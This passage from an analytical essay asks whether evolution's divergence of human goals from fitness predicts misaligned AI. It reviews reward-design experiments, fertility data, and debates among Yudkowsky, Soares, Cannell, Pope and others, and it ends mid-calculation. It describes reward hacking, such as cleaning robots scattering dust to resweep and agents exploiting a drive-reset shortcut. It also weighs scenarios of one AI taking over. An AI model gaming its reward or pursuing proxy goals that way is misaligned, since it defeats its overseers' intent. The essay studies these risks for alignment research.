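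The same paper uses three imaginary cleaning robots to show how proxies fail. The first wants to sweep dusty floors as many times as possible. It cleans well until it finds that it can scatter the dust and sweep again. The second wants dust in its vacuum cleaner, and cleans floors until it discovers that it can vacuum up the soil in a potted plant. The third wants less stuff to exist, and cleans because it believes that cleaning destroys dirt. It would stop if it learned enough physics to see that this is false, even if nothing around it changed.

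### Executing adaptations

Tooby and Cosmides describe evolved organisms as executing adaptations rather than maximizing fitness, a distinction Yudkowsky took up. An animal that executes adaptations keeps doing what helped its ancestors, even in situations where a fitness maximizer would change its behavior because it no longer helped. *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* points out that bread lacks micronutrients that leaves and nuts reliably supplied, but human taste buds don't register the loss. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, if taste buds tried to maximize fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients might start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful. The entry quotes Tooby and Cosmides to explain that this doesn't happen because selection cannot respond to an individual's particular situation and tailor its behavior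 to fit.

Learning that a desire doesn't serve fitness doesn't remove the desire. People who learn that cheeseburgers are bad for them may eat fewer, but the burgers taste as good as before. This counts against the objection that organisms may be maximizing the fitness they expect, using outdated expectations. The objection rests on the idea that how something works doesn't settle what it is trying to do. A chess computer only executes instructions, for example, yet it makes sense to say that it is trying to win. But a chess program that finds a flaw in its plan switches to another, because it was scoring the plan by its chances of winning.

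Executing an adaptation can involve reasoning as well as rote behavior. Astral Codex Ten's *Willpower, Human and Machine* gives the example of opening the fridge for a slice of Swiss cheese. Evolution supplied the hunger, but the person worked out that opening the fridge would help satisfy it.

### When a learner does better with a different goal

So far these are plausible stories. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned the idea into experiments. They defined the optimal reward function as the one that gives a learning agent the highest expected fitness across a range of environments:

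r* = argmax_r E[F(h)].

Here h is the life history of an agent that learns only from the reward r in a randomly drawn environment, and F(h) is the fitness of that history. Rewarding fitness directly is one option, so the optimal reward can never do worse than that. The experiments tested whether it does better.

In one experiment, an agent lived for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. It gained a point of fitness for every step on which it wasn't hungry. Drinking earned no fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions. Every one that beat the best purely fitness-based reward gave the agent less reward for being hungry and thirsty than for being hungry alone. The best penalty for thirst was 0.04, on a scale from −1 to 1. Some reward functions made drinking so attractive that the agents didn't eat enough.

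The locations of food and water changed from one life to the next, so each agent had to learn them. The rule that thirst prevents eating never changed, and the reward captured that rule. SFU's *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, a seminar abstract, describes the same division in people, where evolution has established that food is good and the individual knows where it is.

A second experiment produced something like play. Food was available only inside two boxes, and only in the second half of each agent's life. For a hungry agent, the best reward function gave a reward of −0.01 while one of the boxes was half open and −0.05 otherwise. Agents therefore learned to open the boxes while these were still empty, and could start eating as soon as the food appeared.

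Singh, Lewis and colleagues report a starker case in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. An agent looked for worms at the ends of three corridors and couldn't see a worm until it reached one. Whenever it ate a worm, another appeared in a different corridor. Agents rewarded only for eating averaged 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps, while agents that moved at random averaged 60.5. The agents rewarded only for eating planned so badly that they got stuck, because they expected to find worms where they had found them before. Agents with the best reward function averaged 408.7 worms, and most of their reward was for doing things they had not done recently.

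All this depends on the agent's limitations. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, used the same corridors but let the agent see the worm, and varied how many steps ahead it could plan. An agent that couldn't plan at all moved at random regardless of its reward. An agent that planned eight or more steps ahead could always foresee a meal, and no reward worked better than rewarding it for eating worms. For agents between these extremes, a different reward helped, in some cases as much as planning two steps further ahead. Sorg and colleagues conclude that because agents are often limited, designers should often give them goals other than the designers' own.

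In these experiments, the agents did well because their goals differed from the base objective. Such a gap, including the one between human goals and fitness, is therefore not necessarily a failure of the base optimizer. The results also suggest that proxies are less useful to a more capable agent. However, Sorg and colleagues showed which goals a designer should choose, not whether an agent will drop proxies it no longer needs. An advanced AI may keep them, just as people who understand evolution still want food for its own sake.

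The experiments differ from nature in that a programmer calculates each agent's fitness and picks the best reward. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) removes that role in a simulation of agents hunting for food. Each agent inherits a reward function from its parent and learns from it during its life. Births and deaths depend on age and energy, so rewards that make a population grow can spread without anyone scoring them.

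### Why people enjoy eating

Economists reached a similar conclusion by another route. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, asked why people value anything besides successful descendants. In their model, an agent decides whether to accept an option such as eating some food. It will succeed (say, survive to reproduce) with probability p if it eats and q if it doesn't, but it has only noisy signals of both. The true advantage of eating is Δ = p − q, and the agent's estimate of that advantage is δ. Success is worth 1 to the agent, and the act of eating is worth y, so it eats when

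y + δ > 0.

If y is zero, the agent cares only about success and eats purely as a means to it. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that the y that maximizes fitness satisfies

E{Δ | δ = −y} = 0.

When the agent can't decide, the two options should be equally good for it on average. Setting y to zero achieves this only if the agent is right, on average, when it thinks eating makes no difference.

In one example, the agent knows p, its chance of success if it eats, exactly, and p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Its chance of success without eating is always 1/3, but its signal of that chance is pure noise, also equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. When the two chances look equal, p averages 1/2, so eating is better by 1/6 on average. The best value of y, the agent's taste for eating, is 1/3. The agent succeeds 50% of the time without this taste and about 52.5% of the time with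 it. An agent that knew both chances would succeed 55.6% of the time, so the taste makes up for nearly half of the loss caused by the agent's ignorance.

Samuelson and Swinkels argue that selection can adjust people's tastes more easily than it can give them better knowledge, even though knowledge would seem a more direct remedy. Selection can easily make people like carrots slightly more or slightly less, and keep whichever works. Giving them inborn knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on health would require trial and error across a vastly larger space. People can't learn this for themselves in time either, because healthy births are too rare to reveal which nutrients helped. Samuelson and Swinkels also cite an earlier model by the economist Arthur Robson, in which someone who judged foods only by their effect on the number of descendants would have too small a sample to learn from.

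Grandchildren are visible, so a person could easily want them, but could still have no way to tell which of today's choices would produce more of them.

The model also implies that the strength of a desire is a poor guide to how much its object contributed to fitness, because desires make up for errors of judgment. Courtship, for example, needs no appeal of its own if people like sex and know that courtship leads to it. Temptation may also have a function. Samuelson and Swinkels suppose that ancestral hunters could judge the dangers of a hunt fairly well but could not judge the risk of famine, since years of plenty are little evidence about the next year. It would then make sense for a steak within reach to be hard to refuse, and for a distant one to leave more room for judgment. They argue that the resulting inner conflict is not simply a mismatch between modern life and the ancestral environment.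 Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utility*, make a similar case about people who choose things they then enjoy less than expected. So a strange feature of human motivation isn't by itself evidence of objective drift.

### A reward that worked until the world changed

In all these models, the best goals are best for the environments where selection took place. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Chase Metoyer (2026) tested what happens to such a goal when a new option appears.

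Metoyer's agents solved puzzles in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds with keys, doors and boxes. They learned by PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Besides the reward for solving the puzzle, they received a reward for satisfying four inborn drives: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping something, and opening a box or opening or closing a door. Each drive has a level of need, h, which starts at 0.5 and falls when the agent does the relevant thing. The total drive is

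V = Σ wₖhₖ²,

where wₖ is the weight of drive k, and the agent's reward at each step is the amount by which V falls. Three numbers define each drive: its weight, how far one event relieves it, and how fast the need returns.

Metoyer ran two searches for good values of these twelve numbers, with 120 candidates each. One search guessed at random, and the other, CMA-ES, adjusted its guesses toward candidates that had done well. Metoyer scored each candidate by the average success rate, over all of training, of agents that used it to learn two tasks (the area under the learning curve). Metoyer then froze one winner from each search and tested both on a third task that neither search had used. The search plan and the main tests were public before the searches began.

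The table gives the mean area over 20 runs, with the number of runs that solved the task in brackets.

| Reward | DoorKey (used in search) | UnlockPickup (used in search) | KeyCorridor (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.286 (8) | 0.003 (0) | 0.004 (0) |
| Task plus novelty | 0.603 (17) | 0.006 (0) | 0.064 (0) |
| Drives from random search | 0.867 (20) | 0.294 (3) | 0.298 (0) |
| Drives from CMA-ES | 0.837 (20) | 0.349 (8) | 0.457 (4) |
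| Hand-designed drives | 0.903 (20) | 0.073 (1) | 0.768 (20) |

Drives found by search helped on all three tasks, including the new one. This supports Singh and colleagues' claim that rewarding things other than success can produce more success. The CMA-ES drives did better than the random-search drives on the new task, but Metoyer found no reliable difference between them on the two tasks used in the search.

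The hand-designed drives did far better than the searched ones on KeyCorridor, where Metoyer had set them to respond only to picking up a key and opening the locked door. The searched drive for opening doors rewards an agent only once per attempt, and KeyCorridor has several doors, so the agent may get that reward for opening the wrong one. Metoyer hasn't tested this explanation, but if it is right, this is an ordinary case of a proxy that fits a new environment less well than the ones it came from.

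For the main test, Metoyer returned to DoorKey and trained new agents from scratch with the CMA-ES drives. Half of them had an extra action, absent during the search, that reset every need to zero without penalty. Without the action, the mean area was 0.829 and all 20 runs solved the task. With it, the mean area was 0.136 and only 4 of 20 runs solved the task. That area is lower than the 0.286 for agents with no drives, although that figure comes from a separate set of runs. The agents were still rewarded for solving the puzzle, so the drives were now hindering them instead of helping.

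Metoyer had predicted the collapse from the weights. They add up to about 2.56, and every need starts at 0.5, so the total drive at the start is 2.56 × 0.5² = 0.64, which is also the maximum reward these drives can give in one attempt. An agent would normally have to look around and handle keys and doors to get this reward, and those actions also solve the puzzle, but pressing the reset once at the start gives it the full amount.

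The agents did not end up pressing the reset button constantly, however. Late in training they pressed it on 7.9% of steps, less than the 14.3% expected from choosing among the seven actions at random, and their overall behavior remained close to random. They look more like learners whose drives no longer led to useful behavior than like the maze agent that walks skillfully to the wrong object.

The experiment shows that a reward can be selected for usefulness, help on a task outside the search that selected it, and still be worse than nothing once a shortcut appears. It can't show how often this happens, because Metoyer tested only one set of drives on one task, with a shortcut that acted directly on the needs. Metoyer also didn't test whether a search that included the reset would have found drives that resist it. The agents began learning after the shortcut appeared, much as a child inherits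 ancient tastes and grows up among sweets. By contrast, an AI that meets a new situation after training has ended already has whatever goals its network learned.

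## How far human goals have departed from fitness

The third step of the argument from evolution is that human goals depart from fitness. Some couples have two children, love them, and use contraception from then on. They wanted children, as their ancestors did, but turned down many chances to have more. They leave about enough descendants to replace themselves, and there are more humans than ever before. Whether they have departed from fitness depends on whether we measure what people want, what they do, how many descendants each of them leaves, or how many humans exist. Much of the dispute about the third step comes from people using different measures.

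### What people want

Soares's claim in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* is mainly about what people want. People regularly give up fitness for other things they value, even now that they can understand what fitness is.

Sotala replies that human desires have changed less than this suggests. The sex drive was never enough to produce surviving children, because children die without years of care. Selection therefore also favored wanting children and wanting to look after them, and most people still have these desires. Sotala cites a 2022 study in which 78% of the people polled had children or wanted them. He thinks even new pastimes serve old desires, since people play computer games for a good story, for company or to feel competent.

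Soares and Sotala can both be right, because wanting children is different from wanting fitness. Parents who want two children can be content with two, while someone who wanted fitness would want another whenever it would add to their long-run number of descendants. The pseudonymous writer TekhneMakre gives a more extreme test in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), a dialogue with Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI. If all of humanity consisted of copies of one person, that person's genes could hardly do better. TekhneMakre finds the idea revolting and expects others do too.

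Cannell thinks some people do want something close to fitness. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), he points to the old nobility's concern with bloodlines and to the biblical command to be fruitful and multiply. But noble families often had reason to want few heirs, since many would divide the estate. Their concern with bloodlines is better evidence that they wanted descendants than that they wanted as many as possible.

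### What people do when a proxy loses its link to fitness

Liking sweet foods helped human ancestors because the sugar in them supplied energy. Artificial sweeteners such as sucralose activate the same receptors on the tongue but supply almost no energy. People still enjoy drinks sweetened with them, even when they know this.

Artificial sweeteners clearly separate a proxy, sweet taste, from the energy it once tracked, but they are a poor example of lost fitness. Energy was itself only a proxy for fitness, and more of it stops helping once food is plentiful. Many people choose diet drinks because too much sugar harms them, and they may be healthier for making the switch.

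Contraception breaks a link much closer to fitness, the one between sex and births. People who use it usually know that sex can lead to births, so ignorance doesn't explain their behavior. Their reasons may still come from evolved desires. A couple may avoid a third child to take better care of the first two, in which case the evolved desire to care for children limits the results of the evolved desire for sex.

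Contraception is also less of a break with the past than Yudkowsky's account of a sudden burst of technology implies. Cannell notes that devices resembling condoms are at least 5,000 years old. Sotala adds that foragers limited their families by infanticide, citing fieldwork among the Ayoreo of Bolivia in which 54 of 141 births ended that way. Foragers must carry and feed children who contribute little until their teens, while farmers can soon put theirs to work and have larger families. Sotala infers that people have always weighed children against other things and that modern couples are doing the same under new conditions. One of his commenters agrees that the drives are the same but guesses that even foragers probably had enough children to maintain their numbers, whereas the same drives now produce fewer and fewer.

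Sperm donation is a better test than contraception, because a donor can increase his fitness without most of the work and expense of raising children. He passes on half of his genes to each child, just as he would to a child he brought up, so a man who cared only about fitness would have few better uses for his time. Gwern's *Ethical sperm donation* quotes a report that the average donor at Cryos, a large Danish sperm bank, can assume he has fathered 25 children. Another donor found out that he had 70, and his total seems to have passed 200 by 2013.

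Yet men are rarely very interested in donating sperm, as TekhneMakre observes. The low number of donors somewhat overstates this lack of interest, since sperm banks reject many applicants and many countries limit how many families one donor can help. Still, if most men wanted fitness above all, they would compete fiercely to donate and campaign against the limits. Egg donation is weaker evidence because it requires hormone injections and a medical procedure.

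Cannell replies that some people go to great lengths to donate sperm for little or no pay, and that a few have committed serious crimes to father more children. He also mentions Elon Musk's many children. TekhneMakre accepts that the most prolific donors probably count as pursuing fitness but says that Musk does not, because he could have had far more children by donating. The remaining cases show that human minds can pursue something close to fitness, but they are a small minority, so human evolution did not usually produce such minds.

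Another defense is that people do pursue fitness, but with limited brainpower. *Deprecated: Some humans are fitness maximizers*, a reply to Soares that its author no longer fully stands behind, treats someone who relies on rough proxies as a mediocre optimizer of fitness. On this view, people overlook unusual ways to have descendants because looking for them takes too much thought. A commenter replies that sperm banks make this implausible, since everyone has heard of them and can see without effort that they lead to more children. The commenter thinks that inventing strange ways to spread one's genes took too much effort in the ancestral environment, so selection never favored people who tried. This explains why people lack the goal of fitness, so it doesn't support the claim that they pursue it.

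### How many descendants people leave

Counting descendants doesn't require interpreting anyone's motives, and Cannell uses this to dismiss much of the evidence about contraception. In many species only a tiny fraction of individuals reproduce, and selection depends on some failing to. Whether an individual dies young or chooses to have no children makes no difference to which genes spread.

TekhneMakre answers that it matters what the individual was trying to do. A stag that loses every fight leaves no offspring despite its efforts, whereas many childless people could have had children if they had tried. A low number of descendants is evidence about a person's goals only if that person could have had more.

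Opportunities to raise children have grown greatly, but births per woman have fallen. The worldwide average peaked at 5.3 in 1963, according to *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026). *World Population Prospects 2024*, the United Nations' current edition, puts it at 2.3, down from 3.3 in 1990. More than half of all countries are below 2.1, the level that keeps a population constant in the long run without migration.

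In *Terra Incognita* (2026), the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimate that humanity's fertility rate has probably fallen below replacement this year, for the first time. In AEI's *The global fertility crisis is worse than you think*, Fernández-Villaverde argues that the replacement rate for the whole world is closer to 2.2 children per woman than 2.1. In some emerging economies, fewer girls are born because of selective abortion, and more girls die young, so each woman must have slightly more children to replace herself.

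A fall in average family size doesn't by itself mean that anyone has done badly at spreading their genes. Selection depends on how many descendants people leave compared with others, so if every family halved in size, no gene would become rarer relative to its rivals. Small families might even be the best strategy. Mace, in *When not to have another baby*, points out that a "Darwinian demon" that reproduced as fast as possible would not succeed in the real world, because parents also have to invest in the children they already have. If two well-educated children end up with more descendants than four poor ones, parents who stop at two have higher fitness.

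For this to work, the children of small families must have many more children than the children of large families do. Suppose one couple has four children, and everyone in the next two generations has two. The couple will have 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 great-grandchildren. A couple with two children can match this only if their children and grandchildren average about 2.8 children each, 41% more than the other family's. Wealth would have to raise fertility substantially in both generations.

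Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, studied about 14,000 Swedes born between 1915 and 1929 and their descendants. People who had few children had more economically and socially successful descendants for up to four generations, but fewer descendants in the long run. The researchers conclude that limiting family size makes sense as a way to help one's children and grandchildren succeed in modern society, but they reject the hypothesis that it increases fitness.

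Jason Collins's *Socioeconomic status versus fitness* distinguishes two trade-offs. Having more children can leave less money and education for each of them, and it can also reduce the number of children each of them later has. Evidence of the first trade-off is often mistaken for evidence of the second. An investment in a child's success increases fitness only if it eventually leads to more descendants, and in the Swedish data it didn't.

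The Swedish study covers one country, whose welfare state may have made wealth less important for raising a family. It also compares people who chose different family sizes, so other differences between them may explain part of the result. But the puzzle is much older than this study and extends beyond Sweden. Liu and Lummaa (2013) describe how, in 1986, Daniel Vining challenged evolutionary accounts of modern behavior by observing that high-status families did not use their greater resources to have more children.

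That pattern may now be changing. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that recent fertility declines are mostly in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer and less educated women, and they expect richer and better-educated people within each country to have more children than the rest. If so, status will again predict relative fitness, but even the families with the most resources will often have fewer than two children, and hardly anyone will be using their resources to maximize fitness.

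The number of descendants people leave gives the clearest evidence that human goals have departed from fitness. People have more food, safer births and healthier children than their ancestors had, but they use little of this advantage to leave more descendants.

### How many humans exist

Cannell reaches the opposite conclusion by counting people. He takes evolution's objective to be something like the number of copies of the genes that define humans. The human population is more than 10,000 times that of a typical great ape species, so he considers human evolution a spectacular success at alignment. In his view, the details of how people think don't matter when there are this many copies.

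The argument has a simple formal version. Let W₀ be the world before human culture took off and W_T the world today. People changed one into the other by pursuing B, the mixture of goals in human brains:

W_T = opt(W₀, B).

Cannell then scores the result by evolution's objective, E, and finds that E(W_T) is very large. Since people were optimizing for B, not E, he concludes that any difference between the two has done little damage so far.

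Cannell also proposes a test. If intelligence usually led minds away from fitness, there should be traces of species that became intelligent, stopped reproducing and died out, such as intelligent dinosaurs or elephants that built cities. Nobody has found any. This is weak evidence because no other species is known to have reached that stage. If humans are the first on Earth to do so, there would be no ruins whether such species usually survive or usually die out. *The Great Filter hypothesis* raises the possibility that low fertility stops civilizations from lasting long enough for others to notice them.

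TekhneMakre mainly objects that selection does not favor genes for increasing the total number of copies. Suppose gene A makes its carriers reproduce slightly more but makes every member of the species, carrier or not, reproduce slightly less. Gene B does the reverse. A spreads to the whole species and B disappears, even if this drives the species to extinction. The trees that shaded out the bushes spread in the same way. Selection within a species therefore does not favor a large population.

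Cannell replies that selection also operates between groups and between species, so a gene as harmful as A will eventually disappear along with its carriers. Another commenter supports him by imagining a gene that cuts a population from a million to ten but is carried by all ten survivors. The gene would score perfectly on relative frequency, which seems an odd kind of success. TekhneMakre agrees that species compete but says that nearly all the selection that shaped human brains happened within the species. This reply is strong because the argument from evolution is about the process that produced human motives, and in that process humans mostly competed with other humans.

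Cannell insists that his argument doesn't depend on this detail, because humans would score well on any reasonable measure. But a high score may have little to do with an organism's own goals. One commenter suggests measuring success by a population's total body mass and adds that only cattle do better than humans. Cattle do so because people breed them for food, not because they want to. Likewise, the maze agent that seeks red things gets a perfect score as long as every door is red.

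TekhneMakre similarly argues that people developed farming and medicine because they wanted to eat and stay alive. For a long time this also increased the population, but that was a side effect of people's growing power and isn't evidence that anyone was aiming for it. What people want shows in what they keep doing once they no longer need to do it for some other reason.

Population also responds slowly to changes in behavior. The United Nations expects the world's population to grow from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then decline slightly by 2100. Past growth has left the world with many young people who have yet to have children, and this accounts for 79% of the increase expected by 2054. The population can therefore keep growing for decades after the average family has become too small to sustain it. *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate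 for the first time* (Ben Aris, 2026) reports that Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect the peak much sooner, in 2056.

Cannell refuses to count a future decline in fitness because, he says, using a predicted failure to show that the human case is a failure assumes what needs to be proved. TekhneMakre answers that no prediction is necessary, because people's intentions are observable now, and they make it likely that humans with more power would score very low on fitness. Some people already hope for a future that is not about copying DNA at all.

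Cannell is right that the record so far contains no collapse, and that a forecast of one isn't data. But the record alone doesn't support his conclusion that human goals are close to fitness. TekhneMakre came to doubt that "misaligned" is the right word, since natural selection does not plan or care about the future. He proposed "selection-misaligned" for a planner that pursues one thing after a process selected it for another, but the new term doesn't change the evidence about human goals.

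### Whether selection will raise fertility again

Natural selection still acts on humans. If some people have inherited a stronger desire for children, they will tend to leave more descendants, and the desire will spread. In a 2019 paper on the heritability of fertility, Jason Collins and Lionel Page used this reasoning to challenge the United Nations' population forecasts, which assumed that fertility in countries where it had already fallen would settle around a long-term average. Collins and Page assumed instead that children partly inherit their parents' tendency to have large or small families. Children from large families then make up a growing share of each generation, and average fertility rises.

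The result depends on how reliably the tendency passes from parents to children. Suppose that 10% of people belong to a group averaging three children per woman, that everyone else averages 1.6, and that the groups don't intermarry. The table compares the population average if all children follow their parents' pattern with the average if half the children from the larger families switch to the smaller pattern.

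| Generation | All children follow their parents | Half of those from larger families switch |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 1.74 | 1.74 |
| 1 | 1.84 | 1.72 |
| 2 | 1.99 | 1.71 |
| 3 | 2.19 | 1.69 |

With perfect inheritance, fertility rises above the replacement level of 2.1 in three generations, or somewhat less than a century. If half of the children from larger families choose to have smaller ones, the larger families become a smaller share of the population despite having nearly twice as many children. In this example, fertility can rise above replacement only if more than 70% of the children from larger families go on to have large families themselves.

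The heritability of family size, the share of its variation that genetic differences explain, can change over time. When contraception was rare, genes that led to large families may have worked through a strong sex drive or early marriage. Once couples can choose how many children to have, genes that affect the desire for children may matter more. A heritability estimate from one period may therefore be a poor guide to the next. So may a correlation between the family sizes of parents and their children, which can reflect religion and upbringing as well as genes.

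Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, find that where the number of children women have over their whole lives has fallen low, it has not so far risen again. This measure avoids mistaking a delay in births for a decline. More childlessness and smaller families among parents have both contributed to the fall. Geruso and Spears think fertility will probably stay low for a long time. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect only a small rebound, but say a change in the makeup of the population could alter the trend.

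This doesn't refute Collins and Page, because a few decades is barely more than one generation. But culture may keep changing faster than selection can respond. One of Cannell's commenters thinks that groups with larger families now differ from the rest more in culture than in biology, which leaves them open to outside influence. The commenter says that some communities with strong beliefs about having children have resisted the fall in birth rates better than others, but none has avoided it entirely.

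If fertility does recover, it will show that selection has replaced today's people with people who have somewhat different desires, not that today's people were pursuing fitness all along. A separate question is whether such continuing selection makes modern life more like further training than like the use of a finished system.

### Which yardstick matters for AI

The argument from evolution is meant to predict what a trained AI will do once it has options it lacked in training. The best evidence from the human case is therefore what people do when they can get what they want without increasing their fitness. Population growth is much less informative, because for most of history people could not get food, safety and sex without also tending to increase their numbers. Likewise, an AI would have a good record whatever its goals, as long as good behavior was the best way to achieve them.

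On this evidence, human goals have departed from fitness only in part. Reliable contraception lets people avoid having children, yet most still have or want some, which counts against the strong version of the argument. But people also decline easy opportunities to have many more descendants, so their goals have not come to include fitness as such. How worrying the same degree of departure would be in an AI depends on what people need from it. A system that keeps caring somewhat about human welfare might be acceptable as one influence among many, but dangerous if it alone decided everyone's future.

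Cannell himself distinguishes between a population of AIs and a single one. He expects many AI systems to share power, and argues that a population can be well aligned even when most of its members aren't, because their departures in different directions cancel out. He compares a single AI that suddenly took over to one medieval person who gained control of the world by magic. He gives a 50% to 90% chance that the resulting world would still score reasonably well on fitness, and accepts that this leaves a high risk of disaster.

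Departures from fitness cancel out only if they are largely independent, and the fertility data suggest that in humans they are not. Of the 236 countries that Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick studied, 219 have their own downward trend in fertility, beyond whatever the countries have in common, and none of these trends is leveling off. Averaging over more countries does not remove a departure that nearly all of them share. Copies of a single trained model would be even less likely to depart in different directions.

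## Whether evolution resembles a training run

The fourth step of the argument from evolution is that AI training resembles natural selection in whatever way caused human goals to depart from fitness. The main objection is that natural selection shaped human minds only indirectly. It selected genes, which built a brain that could learn, and experience then supplied most of that brain's knowledge, habits and values. Gradient descent changes a network's weights directly, so on this view it corresponds to learning within one person's life, and the counterpart of evolution is the engineer who writes the training code.

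### What selection can adjust

Steven Byrnes made this objection in 2021 in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, which is more about how people will build AGI than about what it will want. He defines the evolution analogy by three features. First, an automated outer search finds an inner algorithm. Second, the search does the real design work, so people can look at the result and still not know how it works. Third, the inner algorithm is intelligent by itself, just as a person can answer a hard question without waiting for their descendants to evolve.

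Byrnes expects AGI to lack at least one of these features, because people are much better than automated searches at designing learning algorithms. A learning algorithm rests on a few general principles that people can work out, but it takes so long to run that a search can't try millions of versions. An image classifier, by contrast, runs in a moment but is far too complicated to write by hand. If each candidate mind had to learn for a year before anyone could judge it, a search in a realistic project might gain only dozens of bits of information, enough to tune a few settings but not to invent a mind.

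Byrnes therefore compares the human genome to the code that sets up a training run. Quintin Pope, a machine learning researcher, develops the comparison in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) by dividing every learner into three levels.

| What the level does | In humans | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sets up the learning process | Genome | Training code |
| Stores what the learner has learned | Connections between neurons | Weights |
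| Applies it to the current situation | Neural activity | Activations (the numbers a network computes as it runs) |

Evolution selects genes. The skills and values a person learns don't enter their genes, so each generation has to learn them again. The genome also has little room for them. Byrnes puts it at less than one gigabyte, while the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, has more than 100 trillion connections (though the number of connections doesn't measure how much they store). Pope concludes that evolution selected a learning process and a set of reward circuits, and did not select values directly. The reward circuits respond to things like sweetness and pain, and reinforce or discourage the behavior that led to them.

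Evolution could still select human values indirectly. If some genes built reward circuits that led people to love their children, those genes spread because of that love. In the experiments by Singh and colleagues, changing only the reward strongly affected what the agents did. The objection therefore doesn't show that evolution had little influence on human values, only that it influenced them in a way that gradient descent doesn't.

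### Ancestral and modern humans as two training runs

Pope thinks it is a mistake to describe contraception, as people often do, as if evolution had trained humans in the ancestral environment and then deployed them in the modern one. Nobody alive today learned anything in the ancestral environment. Ancient and modern people are different learners, with similar genes, who learned from different data.

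The maze agent was trained on red doors and then encountered blue ones. Pope thinks human history is more like training one agent on red doors and then a new agent on blue doors, with the same code and rewards. Two agents with different training will usually behave more differently from each other than one agent does in two environments. Pope therefore thinks that treating human history as a single training run makes AI look less stable than it is.

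On this account, a woman who grew up with contraception learned in a world where sex and births were already separate. Her reward circuits responded to pleasure and closeness, and she learned to value them. She was never trained to pursue births, and contraception wasn't new to her. Her use of it therefore isn't evidence about the inner gap, at least if that means a trained model pursuing the wrong goal when it meets something new.

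Evolution may still be evidence about rewards. Reward circuits that led to many births in one environment led to fewer in another. A programmer who reuses a reward in new surroundings could get a similar surprise, as Metoyer did when new agents learned with the old drives and a reset button. Pope concludes from the similar case of ice cream only that a learner rewarded for doing something will tend to do similar things in future, which everyone already expects of rewards.

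The two-run account works less well for changes within a lifetime. When the contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960, many of the women who took it had grown up without it. They encountered it as adults, while their brains were still learning. Their behavior is some evidence of how existing desires respond to new technology. It doesn't show that they abandoned a goal of maximizing fitness, since few people had that goal.

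Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, raises a different problem in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*. If modern humans are new learners, then a learner's values depend heavily on its data and training conditions. AI developers will keep training more capable systems on new data and by new methods, so Mowshowitz doesn't see why this dependence should reassure anyone. Pope finds the objection baffling because he can't see what else a system's values could come from.

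Pope is right that dependence on training isn't a problem in itself, since it lets developers influence the result. But Mowshowitz's point shows that human history is still relevant under the two-run account. Developers also train one model after another, and a reward that worked for the last model may work badly for the next. Unlike natural selection, though, they can inspect the result and change the reward before training the next model.

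### The comparison Pope prefers

In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022), Pope argues that the relation between people's reward signals and the values they learn is a better guide to AI than evolution is. Human learning and AI training both act directly on the system that does the thinking, and both adjust far more numbers than a genome contains. There are billions of people, with different brains and upbringings, but the human species evolved only once. Researchers can also study people as they learn, whereas much about the ancestral environment is unknown.

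Pope adds that evolution could not have made people value inclusive genetic fitness. No ancestor had the concept, so ancestors didn't vary in how much they valued it, and selection can't act on a trait that doesn't vary. The human writing used to train an AI, by contrast, contains many concepts of what people value. This difference is real, but it applies only to the concept of inclusive genetic fitness, not to a simple wish for many descendants.

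When Pope wrote the essay, he gave human learning about 60% of the weight in his thinking about how goals relate to training, evolution 4%, and everything else 36%. He called these rough estimates and later said he had shifted much of the weight toward results from machine learning.

In an interview with Filan (2023), Pope said that brains and language models both learn mostly by prediction, the brain from its senses and the model from text, and that a smaller amount of reinforcement learning then directs what they have learned. Pope hopes to give AI human-like values by imitating the process that produces them in people. He compares this to copying a painting by hand instead of photographing it. The photograph reproduces the colors more exactly, but the hand-made copy may also reproduce the texture of the brushstrokes or the smell of the paint, even if nobody asked for them.

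Pope's preferred comparison still shows a gap between training and goals. Most people would refuse to press a button that gave them the greatest possible reward but killed someone they loved. He counts this as a failure to pursue the training signal. People also spend their lives learning to predict what they will see, yet they don't sit in dark rooms to make their predictions perfect. Pope later said he had somewhat overstated this, because unpredictable surroundings can become unpleasant in themselves. But he still thinks people rarely care much about predicting well for its own sake.

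Pope agrees with Yudkowsky that training a learner on an objective doesn't put that objective inside it, but they disagree about what the learner gets instead. Pope observes that people's values are usually closely related to what they have found rewarding. Someone who grew up loving dogs probably won't want a future without dogs, and Pope doubts that this would change if the person became much more powerful.

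This supports the weak version of the argument from evolution and counts against the strong one. But billions of people don't provide billions of independent tests, because nearly all of them have similar reward circuits and grow up among other humans. Pope accepts that people are a tiny sample of possible minds, but he thinks evolution provides an even smaller sample.

### Why culture outran genes

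Soares uses human history to support the forecast of a sharp left turn, in which an AI's abilities suddenly outrun its good behavior. He points out that humans used machines to quickly surpass every other animal in how fast and how high they could fly and how much they could carry.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, attributes the human takeoff to the easing of a bottleneck. In most species, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only a slight change in the population's genes remains. Humans began to pass on much more of their learning through culture, so each generation could build on what the last one had learned.

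To estimate how much difference this made, Pope assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second and that a generation lasts 20 years. Twenty years is about 631 million seconds, so

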